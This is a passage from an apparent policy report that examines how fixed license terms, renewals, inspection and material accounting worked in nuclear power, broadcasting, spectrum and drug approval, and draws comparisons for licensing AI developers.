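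Under the timely-renewal rule, a reactor whose owner applies at least five years before its license expires can keep running until the NRC decides, however long that takes. Indian Point 2, north of New York City, ran for five years after its license expired in 2013, while the state and environmental groups fought the renewal. The NRC can also waive the five-year requirement, as it did for Diablo Canyon in California. The owner had planned to close the plant but changed its mind and applied in November 2023, a year before the first unit's license expired. The NRC approved the renewal in April 2026, as the American Nuclear Society's *Power & Operations* reported, about 17 months after that license's expiry date, and the first unit had kept running in the meantime.

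Reviews are getting shorter. In April 2026 the NRC (2026) renewed the license of the Robinson plant in South Carolina after the fastest review in its history, the first it completed under new federal timelines. Faster decisions mean fewer reactors running on expired licenses, but they give reviewers less time to find reasons to deny a renewal.

### Canada's short terms

Canada is the best test of short terms, because its regulator used them on reactors for years and then gave them up. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, published an international comparison from 2002 in which Canada was "unique in the nuclear world" for its standard two-year term for almost all license holders. Power reactors later had terms of about five years, and then ten. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *A Licence Renewal Amendment* (2023), a staff paper on a small research reactor, gives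 the history and the criteria that the commission (CNSC) adopted for longer terms in 2002. Staff could recommend a longer term if:

- the hazards were well understood;
- the operator had a working management system and a good record;
- both sides had effective compliance programs.

The term was also supposed to fit the licensee's planning cycle.

Applicants have since asked for far more than they had before, and have usually got part of it.

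| Facility | Previous term (years) | Term requested | Term granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRB Technologies (tritium lights) | 7 | 15 | 12 |
| Point Lepreau power station | 5 | 25 | 10 |
| Cameco Fuel Manufacturing | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Darlington power station | about 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Pickering power station | 10 | 10 | no decision by late November 2026 |

The license renewal for the Point Lepreau nuclear plant in New Brunswick drew more than 240 submissions. Country 94 reported that CNSC staff had recommended a 20-year license, but the commissioners settled on 10 years, citing strong public interest and reconciliation with Indigenous communities, and required a public update halfway through. Opponents thought even 10 years was too long. In the Canadian Environmental Law Association's *Public trust in nuclear regulator eroded*, lawyer Kerrie Blaise conceded that shorter terms do not remove the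 risks of a nuclear plant, but argued that they compel the regulator to evaluate those risks again. The operator also planned to build two experimental reactors on the site within the decade, and critics feared that it could now do so without a fresh hearing on the main license.

In September 2025, the Darlington plant received the longest nuclear operating license in Canadian history. Ontario Power Generation had asked for 30 years, to match the life it expected from a refurbishment that was replacing the major parts of all four reactors, and staff at the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission agreed. The commission's *Record of Decision DEC 25-H2* (2025) lists the terms others wanted, which ranged from 3 to 20 years. The Michi Saagiig Nations, on whose traditional territory the plant stands, asked for at most 20 years, which they count as a generation, so that the operator would have to answer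 their concerns within a generation. The Saugeen Ojibway Nation asked for at most 10 years and suggested that a three-year term would let the commission check on the government's duties over nuclear waste.

The commissioners wrote that 30 years would have been appropriate on technical and regulatory grounds. They granted 20, partly because the Michi Saagiig Nations had asked for that length and partly because the public needed time to adjust to longer terms. They also required two comprehensive public updates near the plant and an Indigenous engagement program. The commissioners valued the fixed term mainly because it guaranteed the public a hearing.

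CNSC staff did not care much about license length because they saw no strong link between it and how they oversee the plant. Inspections continue, the operator reviews the plant against modern standards every ten years, and the CNSC can amend, suspend or revoke the license at any time. The CNSC used to impose new standards at renewal, but it can now add them during the term. In 2019, partway through the research reactor's license, it added eight new documents and standards to the reactor's requirements.

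Staff were vouching for their own work, so their assurance deserves somewhat less weight. The critics are also right that Canada has given up a forced decision, because a public update doesn't have to end in one.

It is harder to show that forcing a decision did much good. The Darlington renewal took about 16 months from application to decision. At that pace, an operator on a two-year license would spend two-thirds of its time under review, and the regulator's staff would spend that time on the review when they should be inspecting the plant. Reviews for two-year licenses were no doubt lighter, but a light review every two years begins to resemble the one-page renewals of the American animal trade.

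Ontario Power Generation (OPG), which owns the Pickering station east of Toronto, shows little fear of being refused a licence renewal. It has permission to run the four remaining reactors until the end of 2026 and has asked for a ten-year renewal, during which it would refurbish them. The hearing finished on 9 October 2026, according to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Commission public hearing information*. World Nuclear News' *Contracts announced as Pickering refurb approaches* (2026) reported that, about two weeks before the last part of the hearing began, the province of Ontario announced more than CAD 3 billion of refurbishment contracts as site construction got under way. The contracts may allow for cancellation, but a licensee that saw a real chance of refusal would probably not have committed itself so soon, and each signed contract makes refusal more expensive. The CNSC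 says it has no economic mandate, so in principle it cannot take that cost into account.

Other operators now treat 20 years as the normal license term to request. Ontario Power Generation wants it for its first small modular reactor, according to its *Our nuclear operating licences*, and Cameco wants it for a uranium conversion plant. The CNSC scheduled a hearing on Cameco's request for November 2026.

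### What inspection and accounting do

A license term only sets the date of the next decision. Nuclear regulators rely on inspectors and accountants to find out what is happening in the plant before then. CNSC staff work inside OPG's power stations every day. For smaller sites, they follow a ten-year plan that sets a minimum number of inspections, whatever the license term. They adjust the plan each year, and they added an inspection when the research reactor refueled in 2021.

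Cutting inspection can therefore weaken a regulator more than lengthening a term does. In 2026 NRC officials published proposals that would cut direct inspection hours at American plants by 38%, according to the American Nuclear Society. In the earlier example, the developer had $2bn a year and one year left on its license, and the authority detected half of all violations. If detection fell in proportion to inspection hours, which is a crude assumption, the largest violation that the threat of non-renewal deters would fall from $0.83bn to about $0.52bn. Lengthening the remaining term from one year to three and a half would have about the same effect.

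Nuclear material accounting does something else that no license can. Operators keep a ledger of all the uranium and plutonium on a site, and at intervals they stop and measure what is there. The difference between the books and the measurement is "material unaccounted for":

unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a fuel store opens the year with 100,000 kg of uranium, receives 40,000 kg and ships 38,000 kg. It should then have 102,000 kg. If the operator measures 101,940 kg, 60 kg is unaccounted for. In uranium enriched to 2.5%, that is 1.5 kg of uranium-235, and the IAEA's threshold of concern for low-enriched uranium is 75 kg. Inspectors compare the gap with the known error of the scales, check the operator's figures with their own instruments, and use seals and cameras to confirm that nothing moved between visits. Urenco's *2024 Annual Report* (2025)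 describes weighing each cylinder of enriched uranium to satisfy Euratom and other regulators.

The timetable for safeguards checks depends on how quickly someone could turn the material into a bomb. The IAEA aims to detect a loss of separated plutonium within about a month, of plutonium in spent fuel within three months, and of low-enriched uranium within a year. In a very large plant, measurement error alone can exceed a bomb's worth of plutonium. Even so, these checks are why a country can license a plant for 20 years without losing track of the material inside, and why the United States wanted to keep safeguards at Tarapur even when it no longer wanted to sell the fuel.

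A regulator could keep the same kind of ledger for AI chips, which have serial numbers. A ledger of model weights would not work, because it would still balance after someone copied them.

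## What did fixed terms do in radio and spectrum licensing?

Two radio stations that use the same frequency in the same place interfere with each other, so governments license the airwaves. The Radio Act of 1927 let a new agency, the Federal Radio Commission, grant American broadcasters licenses of up to three years. But the commission's first licenses ran for 60 days, and by the early 1930s terms had reached only six months. To renew, a station had to show that it served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity", a phrase that Congress left undefined.

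### Two early refusals

John Brinkley was a Kansas doctor famous for implanting goat glands in men to restore their virility. He also controlled the radio station KFKB, where he diagnosed listeners from their letters three times a day. The appeals court's opinion in *KFKB Broadcasting Ass'n v. Federal Radio Commission* (Robb, 1931) describes one broadcast in which Brinkley prescribed for 44 people he had never met. He told all but ten to buy his numbered remedies, which druggists in his association sold for a fee. Over three months, about nine-tenths of the station's income came from those druggists and Brinkley's hospital.

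KFKB applied for renewal on 20 March 1930. The commission held three days of hearings in May and refused, effective 13 June. The station appealed, and the court let it keep broadcasting until it ruled. KFKB called the refusal censorship, which the Radio Act forbade. Robb answered that the commission had only taken note of the applicant's past conduct and had not screened any broadcast in advance. Robb added that the applicant had the burden of showing that renewal would serve the public.

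The refusal closed the station, but Brinkley soon had a powerful transmitter in Mexico, just across the border from Texas, and went on selling cures to Americans.

Robert Shuler, a Methodist minister in Los Angeles, ran the radio station KGEF for about 23 hours a week and used it to attack city officials and organizations (Orbison 1975, *"Fighting Bob" Shuler and KGEF*). When KGEF applied for renewal in September 1930, citizens protested. An examiner heard ninety witnesses and recommended renewing the license, but the commission refused. It cited, among other reasons, Shuler's attacks on the Roman Catholic Church, his "sensational rather than instructive" broadcasts, and his two convictions for trying to obstruct justice in his radio talks.

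In *Trinity Methodist Church, South v. Federal Radio Com'n*, Groner (1932) upheld the refusal to renew KGEF's license. He accepted that the First Amendment generally prevents the government from stopping publication in advance, but held that the government could refuse to renew the license of someone who had used it to broadcast defamatory and untrue matter. The court had declined to keep KGEF on the air during the appeal, so the station had been silent for about a year by the time of the ruling. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

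The Brinkley refusal rested on a danger to listeners' health, while the Shuler refusal rested largely on what Shuler had said about his church's rivals and his city's politicians. The commission used the same procedure for both and did not have to prove in either case that the station had broken a rule.

### From months to eight years

Congress replaced the commission with the FCC in 1934 and kept the three-year maximum, but the FCC did not grant licenses that long until 1943. Congress raised the maximum to five years for television and seven for radio in 1981, and to eight for both in 1996.

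Broadcasters also came to expect renewal, although the law gave them no right to it. In an early case, the FCC refused to renew the license of WOKO, a station in Albany, New York, that had concealed from the agency who owned part of it. An appeals court overruled the FCC. It conceded that a licensee has no property right in a further term, but wrote that the FCC could not destroy the licensee's investment by withholding renewal unless the public interest required "such a drastic step". NAB (1946), the broadcasters' trade association, reprinted the opinion for its members. The Supreme Court reversed the appeals court later in 1946 and let the refusal stand.

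In the following decades, a rival could apply for a station's frequency when its license came up for renewal, and the FCC was supposed to choose the better applicant. The incumbents nearly always won. In 1972 the owner of a Boston newspaper lost its television license to a rival, in a case the FCC treated as special, and the newspaper soon went out of business. That loss gave broadcasters good reason to lobby for more secure licenses. In 1982 the D.C. Circuit noted that the FCC had never found a television station bad enough to lose an ordinary contest.

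Congress abolished the contests in 1996. The FCC must now renew a license if the station has served the public interest, committed no serious violations and shown no pattern of abuse through smaller ones. It can consider other applicants only after refusing the incumbent. In *ABC can beat Trump FCC's license threat* (2026), the communications lawyer Andrew Jay Schwartzman says that refusing renewal carries "an almost insurmountable burden". In the leverage formula, r, the chance that a violator is refused renewal, has fallen close to zero.

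### The ABC licenses

Events in 2025 and 2026 showed that a regulator can get leverage from license renewals even when it is unlikely to refuse them. Days before Brendan Carr became chairman of the FCC in January 2025, its staff dismissed four complaints about the content of news and political programs. Carr revived the three against ABC, CBS and NBC stations but not the one against a Fox station, according to ABC and Disney's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) in their lawsuit against the agency. In March he opened an investigation into whether diversity programs at Disney, which owns ABC, discriminated in employment. In September he suggested that the FCC might act against ABC over remarks by the late-night comedian Jimmy Kimmel, and ABC suspended Kimmel's show for six days.

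On 27 April 2026, President Trump called for ABC to fire Kimmel over a joke about the first lady. The next day, the FCC ordered all eight stations that ABC owns to apply for license renewal within 30 days. Their licenses were due to expire between December 2028 and August 2031, and six of the eight stations were not yet halfway through their terms. The Reporters Committee, a press-freedom group that filed comments with the FCC, noted that the agency had not called for an early renewal in more than five decades and had never done so for all of a network's own stations at once.

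The FCC gave a different account of its motives in its *Defendants' Combined Motion to Dismiss* (2026). It argued that Disney's answers were still deficient a year into the discrimination investigation, and that a longstanding rule allows it to call for early renewal in support of an investigation. It promised to grant the applications if the stations met the criteria and to hold a hearing if they did not. It also argued that the review did not affect the stations' rights, because a timely-renewal rule would keep them on the air throughout.

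ABC replied that the law did not allow the FCC to grant renewal so early, which left only a refusal or years of proceedings. It had already answered more than 600 requests in the FCC's investigations and handed over more than 13,000 pages. As an example of the pressure, ABC cited Trump's televised address on 16 July, which he wanted the networks to carry live. ABC kept the address off its broadcast channel but streamed it online. It said it would not ordinarily have streamed the address and did so after weighing the risk of retaliation. This is a litigant's account of its own motives, but Carr then publicly confirmed that the FCC would consider the decision not to broadcast the address in its license review, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *FCC Chairman Brendan Carr targets news outlets* (2026).

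The American Civil Liberties Union and three other organizations argued in *Comments of American Civil Liberties Union, Future of Free Speech* (2026) that the review was unconstitutional coercion and would also chill speech at stations the FCC was not reviewing. Meanwhile, according to Law360's *FCC Denies It's Foot-Dragging Review Of Philly TV License*, the FCC was asking the D.C. Circuit to reject an advocacy group's attempt to make the agency review a challenge to a Fox station's license in Philadelphia.

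On 25 November, Judge Loren AliKhan stopped the FCC's review of ABC's licenses with a preliminary injunction. She found that ABC was likely to prove retaliation, and that early renewal proceedings could chill "a broadcaster of ordinary firmness" because it could lose its licenses (Reason, *A federal judge blocks the FCC's review of ABC's licenses*, 2026). She also rejected the FCC's request to dismiss the case, according to *Judge Halts ABC Early License Renewal Order* (Lindsay, 2026). The injunction is temporary, and an FCC spokesperson said the decision was wrong and the agency expected to win.

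The judges of 1932 did not consider it censorship to refuse to renew a license because of past broadcasts, while AliKhan considered merely starting the review to be probable retaliation. Much of the difference is that courts now protect speech more strongly. In both cases, though, a renewal test as vague as "the public interest" lets an official raise almost any grievance, and the licensee has to guess which ones will count. An AI license with a similar test would carry the same risk. The ABC case also shows that an eight-year term gives little security if the authority can demand early renewal whenever it likes.

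### Why mobile operators want long licenses

Mobile phone licenses raise fewer questions about speech and more about investment. An operator often pays for its license at auction, before it has any customers on the new frequencies, and then spends years putting equipment on thousands of masts.

Suppose an upgrade costs $100m and earns $20m a year, and the operator discounts future income at 8%. The upgrade takes almost seven years to pay for itself. With ten years left on the license, the income is worth $134m, so the operator should build. With three years left, it is worth only $52m. An operator that expected to lose its license after 15 years would therefore stop making such upgrades around the eighth year, and one with a three-year license would never make them.

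As with the compute cluster in the earlier example, a licensee risks less if its equipment keeps some value elsewhere or if renewal is likely. Regulators can therefore encourage investment with a longer term or a firmer promise of renewal.

Under the European Union's Electronic Communications Code of 2018, a license of limited duration for the main mobile broadband frequencies must last at least 15 years, and governments must give operators predictable conditions for at least 20. A government can meet the 20-year requirement by extending a 15-year license, but it must publish the criteria for an extension before it grants the license. Exceptions include experiments and short-term projects. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Networks Act that would give operators longer licenses and make renewal the normal outcome. The European Parliament and the member states' governments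 must approve the proposal before it can become law.

It is hard to measure how much a longer license adds to investment. Countries rarely change the term without also changing the price, the coverage duties or the number of operators, and a government that offers long licenses may be friendlier to investors in other ways. A simple comparison between countries would attribute the effects of all these differences to the license term.

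### The 3.5 GHz band

The United States came close to running an experiment with the Citizens Broadband Radio Service (CBRS), which occupies 150 megahertz around 3.5 GHz, a band the Navy uses for radar. The FCC opened the band to three tiers of users. The Navy and other existing users come first, holders of priority licenses come second, and anyone with approved equipment may use whatever is left. An automated database assigns the channels.

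In its 2015 rules, the FCC limited the priority licenses to three years, with no renewal. A holder who wanted to continue would have to bid again, although bidders in the first auction could apply for two consecutive terms. Each license would cover a census tract, an area of a few thousand people, so that a factory, hospital or rural internet provider could afford one.

This was less harsh than it looks because the FCC required CBRS equipment to work across the whole band. A company whose license ran out could keep its network running in the unlicensed tier, though without protection from interference. In the example above, such an operator might lose a quarter of its income after three years, while an ordinary licensee would lose all of it.

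The large mobile companies still objected. Their trade association, CTIA, and T-Mobile asked the FCC in 2017 to change the rules, arguing mainly that nobody would build a large network on such short licenses for such small areas. Industrial companies and small internet providers defended the original design, especially the small areas, and warned that the changes would price them out. In October 2018 the FCC sided largely with the mobile companies. It lengthened the term to ten years, made the licenses renewable, and enlarged the areas from census tracts to counties. In exchange, holders had to show they were providing substantial service by the end of the first term.

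The FCC held the auction in the summer of 2020. It sold 20,625 of the 22,631 licenses on offer to 228 bidders, for about $4.6 billion. Verizon and Dish, a satellite television company that was building a mobile network, paid about three-fifths of that. Cable companies, electric utilities and the tractor maker John Deere also won licenses, so the changes did not limit the licenses to phone companies.

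The auction cannot settle the argument, because the FCC never sold a three-year license and changed the license areas at the same time as the term. County licenses would probably have attracted larger bidders whatever their length. The result does show that companies will pay billions for renewable ten-year rights to a band they must share with the Navy. The 2015 design remains interesting for AI because a holder whose license expired would have had worse service instead of a shutdown. Such a fallback puts less of the holder's investment at risk, but it also gives the authority less leverage.

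### A license that wears away

Short licenses discourage investment, while permanent ones let a holder keep a resource that somebody else could use better. *Depreciating Licenses* (2022), by the economists Glen Weyl and Anthony Lee Zhang, proposes a compromise. A depreciating license has no end date, but each year a fixed share of it reverts to the state, and the holder has to buy that share back. In a simple version, the holder names a price for the whole license, pays the state a fixed percentage of that price every year, and must sell to anyone who offers that price.

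Suppose a license holder earns $20m a year from a frequency, discounts at 10%, and pays 10% a year of the price it names for the license. The license is worth $100m to it, because it keeps $10m a year after the payment, a 10% return. Naming $130m to scare off buyers would raise the payment to $13m a year. Naming $80m would save $2m a year, but the holder might have to sell a $100m license for $80m. A rival that could earn $24m a year would value the license at $120m, so it could buy at $100m and both sides would accept the result. The holder prices most honestly when the yearly percentage is close to the chance that a better user will appear. With a lower percentage, it still gains by overstating the price, as the owner of a permanent license would.

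Suppose the holder can make an improvement that adds $2m a year forever. With a permanent license, the improvement would be worth $20m. With the depreciating license, it would be worth $10m, since the holder must name a higher price and pay more each year. Under an ordinary ten-year license without renewal, it would be worth $12.3m if made at the start and only $1.8m if made in the last year. The depreciating license weakens the incentive to invest equally in every year, so investment does not collapse as an end date approaches.

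Weyl and Zhang designed their license to move a resource to whoever will pay most for it. A safety regulator would want the resource to go to whoever is most careful, or to nobody, and a price cannot do that. Their scheme could still help allocate a scarce good such as computing power, but someone would have to decide separately who may bid. It might also make safety worse, because a developer that skipped expensive tests could afford to name a higher price.

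### Spectrum that nobody uses

Companies sometimes buy frequencies and leave them idle. They may be waiting for equipment to get cheaper, hoping to resell at a profit, or keeping a competitor out. A use-it-or-lose-it rule requires the holder to serve a certain area or share of the population by a certain date or forfeit the license. The deadline falls partway through the license term, and the authority can measure whether the holder has met the requirement.

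Holders have an incentive to put up just enough transmitters to satisfy the rule, even if they serve almost nobody. Those who fail to do even that can contest the loss of their licenses for years. In 2012 the FCC ended hundreds of high-frequency licenses belonging to FiberTower, a company that carried traffic for mobile networks, because it had not provided enough service. FiberTower argued that demand had been slow to develop. It went through bankruptcy, won part of its appeal in 2015 and sold itself to AT&T. In 2018 the FCC let AT&T keep many of the licenses in exchange for giving up others and paying $27m.

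Dish's parent company, EchoStar, fared much better under the same kind of threat. In May 2025 Carr opened a review of whether EchoStar was meeting its obligations to build a 5G network and using its satellite frequencies properly. The company complained that the uncertainty had frozen its investment plans. By September it had agreed to sell frequencies to AT&T for about $23 billion and to SpaceX for about $17 billion, and Carr closed the review. Within four months, the threat of losing the licenses had moved the frequencies to companies eager to use them, but EchoStar was promised about $40 billion for licenses it had been in danger of losing without compensation.

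In the CBRS band, a priority licensee that is not using its channel in an area keeps the license, but the band's database lets others use the channel there until the licensee turns on its own network. Nobody has to prove that the licensee failed to use the channel, and buying a license to keep rivals out achieves very little. This works because a radio channel can switch users in minutes and a temporary user leaves nothing behind. Owners of idle AI chips could similarly rent them out, but this approach would not work for model weights.

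## What did fixed terms do in drug approval?

Most countries forbid companies to sell a new drug until a regulator has weighed its benefits against its risks. In the European Union, the license to sell one is a marketing authorization, which can last one year, five years or indefinitely. A company with a one-year drug license usually knows years in advance which clinical trial the license depends on, whereas American broadcasters had to show at renewal that they had served the public interest, a test Congress never defined.

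### One year, five years or no end date

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses many new drugs for the whole EU. Its human medicines committee gives an opinion, and the European Commission then makes the legally binding decision.

A standard authorization lasts five years. Regulators then weigh the benefits and risks again, and a renewed authorization has no end date unless there are safety concerns, according to EUPATI's *Non-standard marketing authorisations*, part of a training course for patients. A drug therefore normally goes through renewal only once. Five years of ordinary use can reveal side effects that trials can miss. For example, a trial with 3,000 patients has about a 74% chance of including no case of a side effect that strikes one patient in 10,000.

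A conditional authorization lets a company sell a drug before finishing the usual trials. The drug must be likely to meet a medical need that existing treatments don't, and the company must be likely to supply the missing data later. The license lasts one year at a time and carries "specific obligations", usually trials to complete by a stated date. Under European Commission (2006) rules, the company applies for renewal six months before the license expires. If it applies on time, the old license stays in force until the Commission decides. The rules set no limit on the number of renewals.

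According to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from a research network for children's medicines, the European Parliament gave final approval to new EU drug laws on 25 November 2026. The new regulation enters into force on 23 December, but most of it will apply only from December 2028. EMA expects standard authorizations to be open-ended from the start, which avoids the "unnecessary administrative burden" of renewals. In the compromise text that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in February, the Commission can still limit a drug's authorization to five years if EMA's scientists have safety concerns.

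Conditional authorizations keep their one-year term for the first three years and then come up for renewal every two years. A drug that stayed conditional for ten years would face six renewals instead of the current nine. Lawmakers have dropped the fixed term where it only prompted a general review and kept it where the company still has to give the regulator evidence. Regulators can suspend or revoke any authorization between renewals, and companies must keep reporting side effects. Staff at Canada's nuclear regulator made much the same argument for longer reactor licenses.

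The EU also has a license for drugs whose makers will probably never be able to supply full data, for example because the disease is too rare. *Fast to market vs robustness of data* (Skovlund, 2024) lists it separately from conditional licenses. Regulators reassess these drugs periodically but do not expect the maker to have completed a decisive trial by each review.

### How conditional authorizations end

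EMA reviewed the conditional scheme after ten years and suggested promoting it in areas of medicine where no company had yet used it successfully. By June 2016 the EU had granted 30 conditional authorizations. Eleven had become standard authorizations, companies had given up two for commercial reasons, and 17 were still conditional. The Commission had not revoked or refused to renew any.

The 11 drugs took four years on average to convert. The true average is longer because that figure excludes drugs whose trials were still running, which were disproportionately the slow ones. If the other 17 eventually took six years each, the average for all 28 would be 5.2 years.

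A drug that converts from conditional to full approval after four years goes through three yearly renewals before its evidence is complete. At each one, the committee can do little more than check whether the trial is on schedule and whether anything alarming has turned up. The main decision comes when the trial results arrive, regardless of the renewal date.

EMA has used the scheme far more since that review, recommending 13 conditional authorizations in 2020 and another 13 in 2021. They included the first COVID-19 vaccines. The BioNTech and Pfizer vaccine received a conditional authorization in December 2020 and a standard one in October 2022. The conversion was this quick largely because a trial with more than 40,000 participants was already under way when the Commission granted the license.

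Other drugs failed, including Lartruvo, a treatment for soft tissue sarcomas, a rare group of cancers. It received a conditional authorization in November 2016. In January 2019 its maker, Eli Lilly, reported that patients in a large trial had lived no longer with the drug than without it. The Commission revoked the authorization that July without waiting for a renewal date, and by then Lilly was already taking the drug off the market.

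### Blenrep

GSK's Blenrep treats multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. In August 2020, the European Commission granted it a conditional authorization for adults who had already had at least four treatments. Nobody had yet compared it with another drug, so EMA's committee required a trial, DREAMM-3, against an existing two-drug combination. The committee decided in advance that patients on Blenrep had to live longer without their disease getting worse, as EMA explained when the committee first recommended against renewal.

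DREAMM-3 enrolled 325 patients and gave Blenrep to two of every three. Their disease worsened at about the same rate as in patients on the older drugs. The ratio between the two rates was 1.03, where 1 means no difference, with a margin of error from 0.72 to 1.47.

GSK started taking Blenrep off the American market in November 2022 at the request of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to *Multiple myeloma drug Blenrep authorization should not be renewed, says EMA* (The Pharma Letter, 2023). In Europe, the committee considered the failed trial at the next annual renewal and recommended refusal on 15 September 2023. GSK asked for a re-examination six days later. The committee consulted a panel of cancer specialists, who agreed that the trial had not confirmed the drug's effectiveness. Most of them still thought it could help some patients for whom other treatments were unsuitable,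 EMA reported. The committee upheld its opinion on 14 December, and the Commission issued its decision on 23 February 2024, according to *Blenrep*, EMA's page on the drug.

That was 161 days after the first negative opinion, and Blenrep stayed authorized throughout. If the yearly term ran from the date of the grant, it had expired the previous August. The regulators also softened the effect on patients. In September EMA told doctors to discuss alternatives with patients taking Blenrep. By December it was telling doctors that GSK could keep supplying those patients through special programs.

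In July 2025, 17 months after the refusal, the Commission authorized Blenrep again for a different use. The new license covers Blenrep in combination with other drugs, for patients who have had at least one earlier treatment. GSK had lost its first license for lack of evidence, and its *Blenrep (belantamab mafodotin) combinations approved in EU* attributes the new approval to two new trials, one of which showed that patients lived longer on the Blenrep combination than on a rival one.

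### Translarna

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is a genetic disease, mostly affecting boys, that destroys muscle and eventually kills by weakening the heart and breathing. Translarna, a drug from the American company PTC Therapeutics, was meant for patients who had one type of mutation and could still walk. It received a conditional authorization in July 2014. A follow-up trial failed to confirm that it worked, but the results suggested that it might help boys whose walking was already in decline. In 2016 the committee asked for another trial in those boys, and the yearly renewals continued.

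The new trial had 360 participants, including 185 in the group that should have benefited most. EMA's *Translarna*, its account of the committee's final review, reports that after 18 months, the distance boys could walk in six minutes had fallen by 82 meters on the drug and 90 meters on a placebo. If the drug did nothing, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time.

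The committee recommended refusal on 14 September 2023, and PTC asked for a re-examination. The committee confirmed its opinion on 25 January 2024. The Commission would normally have decided next, but in May it asked the committee to look again at data from ordinary patients. The EU's highest court had also ruled in March, in a case about another drug, on conflicts of interest among EMA's expert advisers, so the agency convened a new panel and went back to an earlier stage of the procedure. The committee recommended refusal again on 27 June, and PTC asked for another re-examination. After a fourth negative opinion in October, the Commission refused renewal on 28 March 2025.

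The refusal to renew Translarna's license came 561 days after the first negative opinion. By then, the drug had been on the European market for more than ten and a half years under a license that lasted one year at a time.

Much of the argument was about a comparison of two patient registries. Boys who had taken Translarna for an average of five and a half years seemed to lose the ability to walk later than boys in an older registry who had not taken it. The committee, which heard from parents several times during the review, thought the two groups differed too much to support a conclusion and gave more weight to the two failed trials.

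The slow pace was understandable because families had almost no other treatment, and boys would have lost months of walking for good if the drug had been mistakenly refused. But health services were paying for a drug that had twice failed to beat a placebo, and its availability may have made families less willing to enter trials of something better. The extra 14 months after January 2024 changed neither the committee's view nor the outcome.

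Some use of Translarna could also continue after the refusal. PTC Therapeutics (2025) said the Commission had indicated that individual countries could still make the drug available, and Duchenne UK's *European Commission decides not to renew the market authorisation of Translarna* reported that it remained approved for use in Britain's National Health Service.

### Makena and the American rules

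The United States has a similar early route to market, called accelerated approval, but without an expiry date. Since 1992 the FDA has been able to approve a drug for a serious condition based on its effect on a measure that probably predicts a real benefit, such as tumor size. The drug's maker must then run a trial to confirm the benefit. According to the research company Prometrika, an American approval continues until the maker asks the FDA to end it or the FDA starts proceedings to do so.

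In February 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a hormone injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. In one trial, fewer women on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks. The trial was too small to show that their babies were healthier, but the FDA took the drop in early births as a sign that they would be. Results from the confirmatory trial, with about 1,700 women, came out in March 2019. Eleven percent of the women on Makena gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% on a placebo, and the babies in the Makena group were no healthier.

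In October 2019 the FDA's outside advisers voted nine to seven to end the approval, and a year later agency staff formally proposed revoking it. The manufacturer asked for a hearing and argued that about three-quarters of the women in the trial lived outside the United States and faced a lower risk of early birth than the Americans who used the drug. At the hearing in October 2022, the advisers voted 14 to one for revocation. The company then offered to withdraw Makena gradually, but the FDA revoked the approval with immediate effect on 6 April 2023. That was four years after the trial had failed and 30 months after the staff's proposal.

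The fight over Makena was unusually long, but late trials were common. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general found that 104 of the 278 accelerated approvals granted had unfinished confirmatory trials. For 35 of those 104, at least one trial was past its planned completion date.

Congress changed the law that December. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug. It must set conditions for the trial, such as a target completion date, by the time of approval, and companies must report progress every 180 days. Congress also shortened the procedure for revoking approval. The FDA first used it against Pepaxto, another myeloma drug, whose trial had raised fears that it shortened patients' lives. The agency gave notice in July 2023 and revoked the approval in February 2024. The manufacturer had already stopped selling Pepaxto in the United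 States, so it had much less to lose than Makena's manufacturer.

Congress gave accelerated approvals milestones and faster revocation instead of an expiry date. Together these achieve much of what a fixed term would. Blenrep's withdrawal in the United States suggests that such rules may matter less than a company's willingness to give in to the regulator. American and European regulators faced the same failed trial, but GSK began withdrawing the drug in the United States, where its license had no end date, well over a year before the European Commission let the European license lapse.

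### Japan's time-limited approvals

Japan set a harder limit for regenerative therapies, which use living cells or genes to repair the body. Since November 2014 it has allowed companies to sell them once small studies suggest that they work. This approval lasts at most seven years, and the ministry can extend it by up to three. To keep selling a therapy, the company has to apply again for full approval, with new data, before the term ends.

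HeartSheet was among the first products to use this route. Its maker, Terumo, grew sheets of cells from a patient's own thigh muscle, which surgeons laid on the failing heart. In September 2015 the ministry approved it for five years, after a trial with only seven patients. Terumo needed longer to collect data, got three more years, and applied for full approval in 2023. In July 2024 the ministry's experts concluded that the data did not show that HeartSheet worked, and Terumo gave it up.

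AnGes's gene therapy Collategene was meant to grow new blood vessels in legs with blocked arteries. It received a five-year approval in March 2019. In June 2024 AnGes withdrew its application for full approval because the follow-up study had not reproduced the earlier results.

Both products outlasted their expiry dates by some months because Japan, too, keeps a license in force while an application is pending. HeartSheet was on the market for nearly nine years on a five-year license. Still, Japanese officials never had to prove that either product was useless. The companies' data were too poor to convert the licenses to full approval, and neither company could keep its product going by asking for another short renewal, as PTC had done with Translarna for a decade.

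Critics have argued from the start that patients and public insurance pay for what amounts to an experiment, and that studies without a randomly chosen comparison group cannot show whether a therapy works. The two failures support the first complaint but only partly rebut the second, because the studies were good enough to justify rejecting the products but might not have been good enough to show that they worked.

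### A date tied to a trial

The table shows how long four drugs kept their licenses after the trial that was supposed to confirm their benefits had reported.

| Drug | Where | Term | Trial reported | License ended | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lartruvo | EU | 1 year | January 2019 | July 2019 | 6 |
| Blenrep | EU | 1 year | November 2022 | February 2024 | 15 |
| Translarna | EU | 1 year | June 2022 | March 2025 | 33 |
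| Makena | US | none | March 2019 | April 2023 | 49 |

Makena, the only one of the four drugs without a fixed term, stayed on the market longest, but four well-known cases are weak evidence. The European drugs lasted for very different lengths of time under the same kind of license, and the one removed fastest had its license revoked. Lilly did not fight to keep Lartruvo on the market, while PTC used every procedure available to keep its drug there.

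A defined test seems to have mattered more than the expiry date. Blenrep's license depended on one measure in one trial, which both sides had accepted in 2020. When the trial failed, GSK could offer expert opinion but no rival measure, and the committee refused renewal even though most of its panel saw some use for the drug. In the leverage formula, an agreed test raises r, the chance that the authority refuses, close to one. With Translarna, the test kept changing, from results in all patients to results in a subgroup and then to a comparison of registries, and each change gave the company a new argument.

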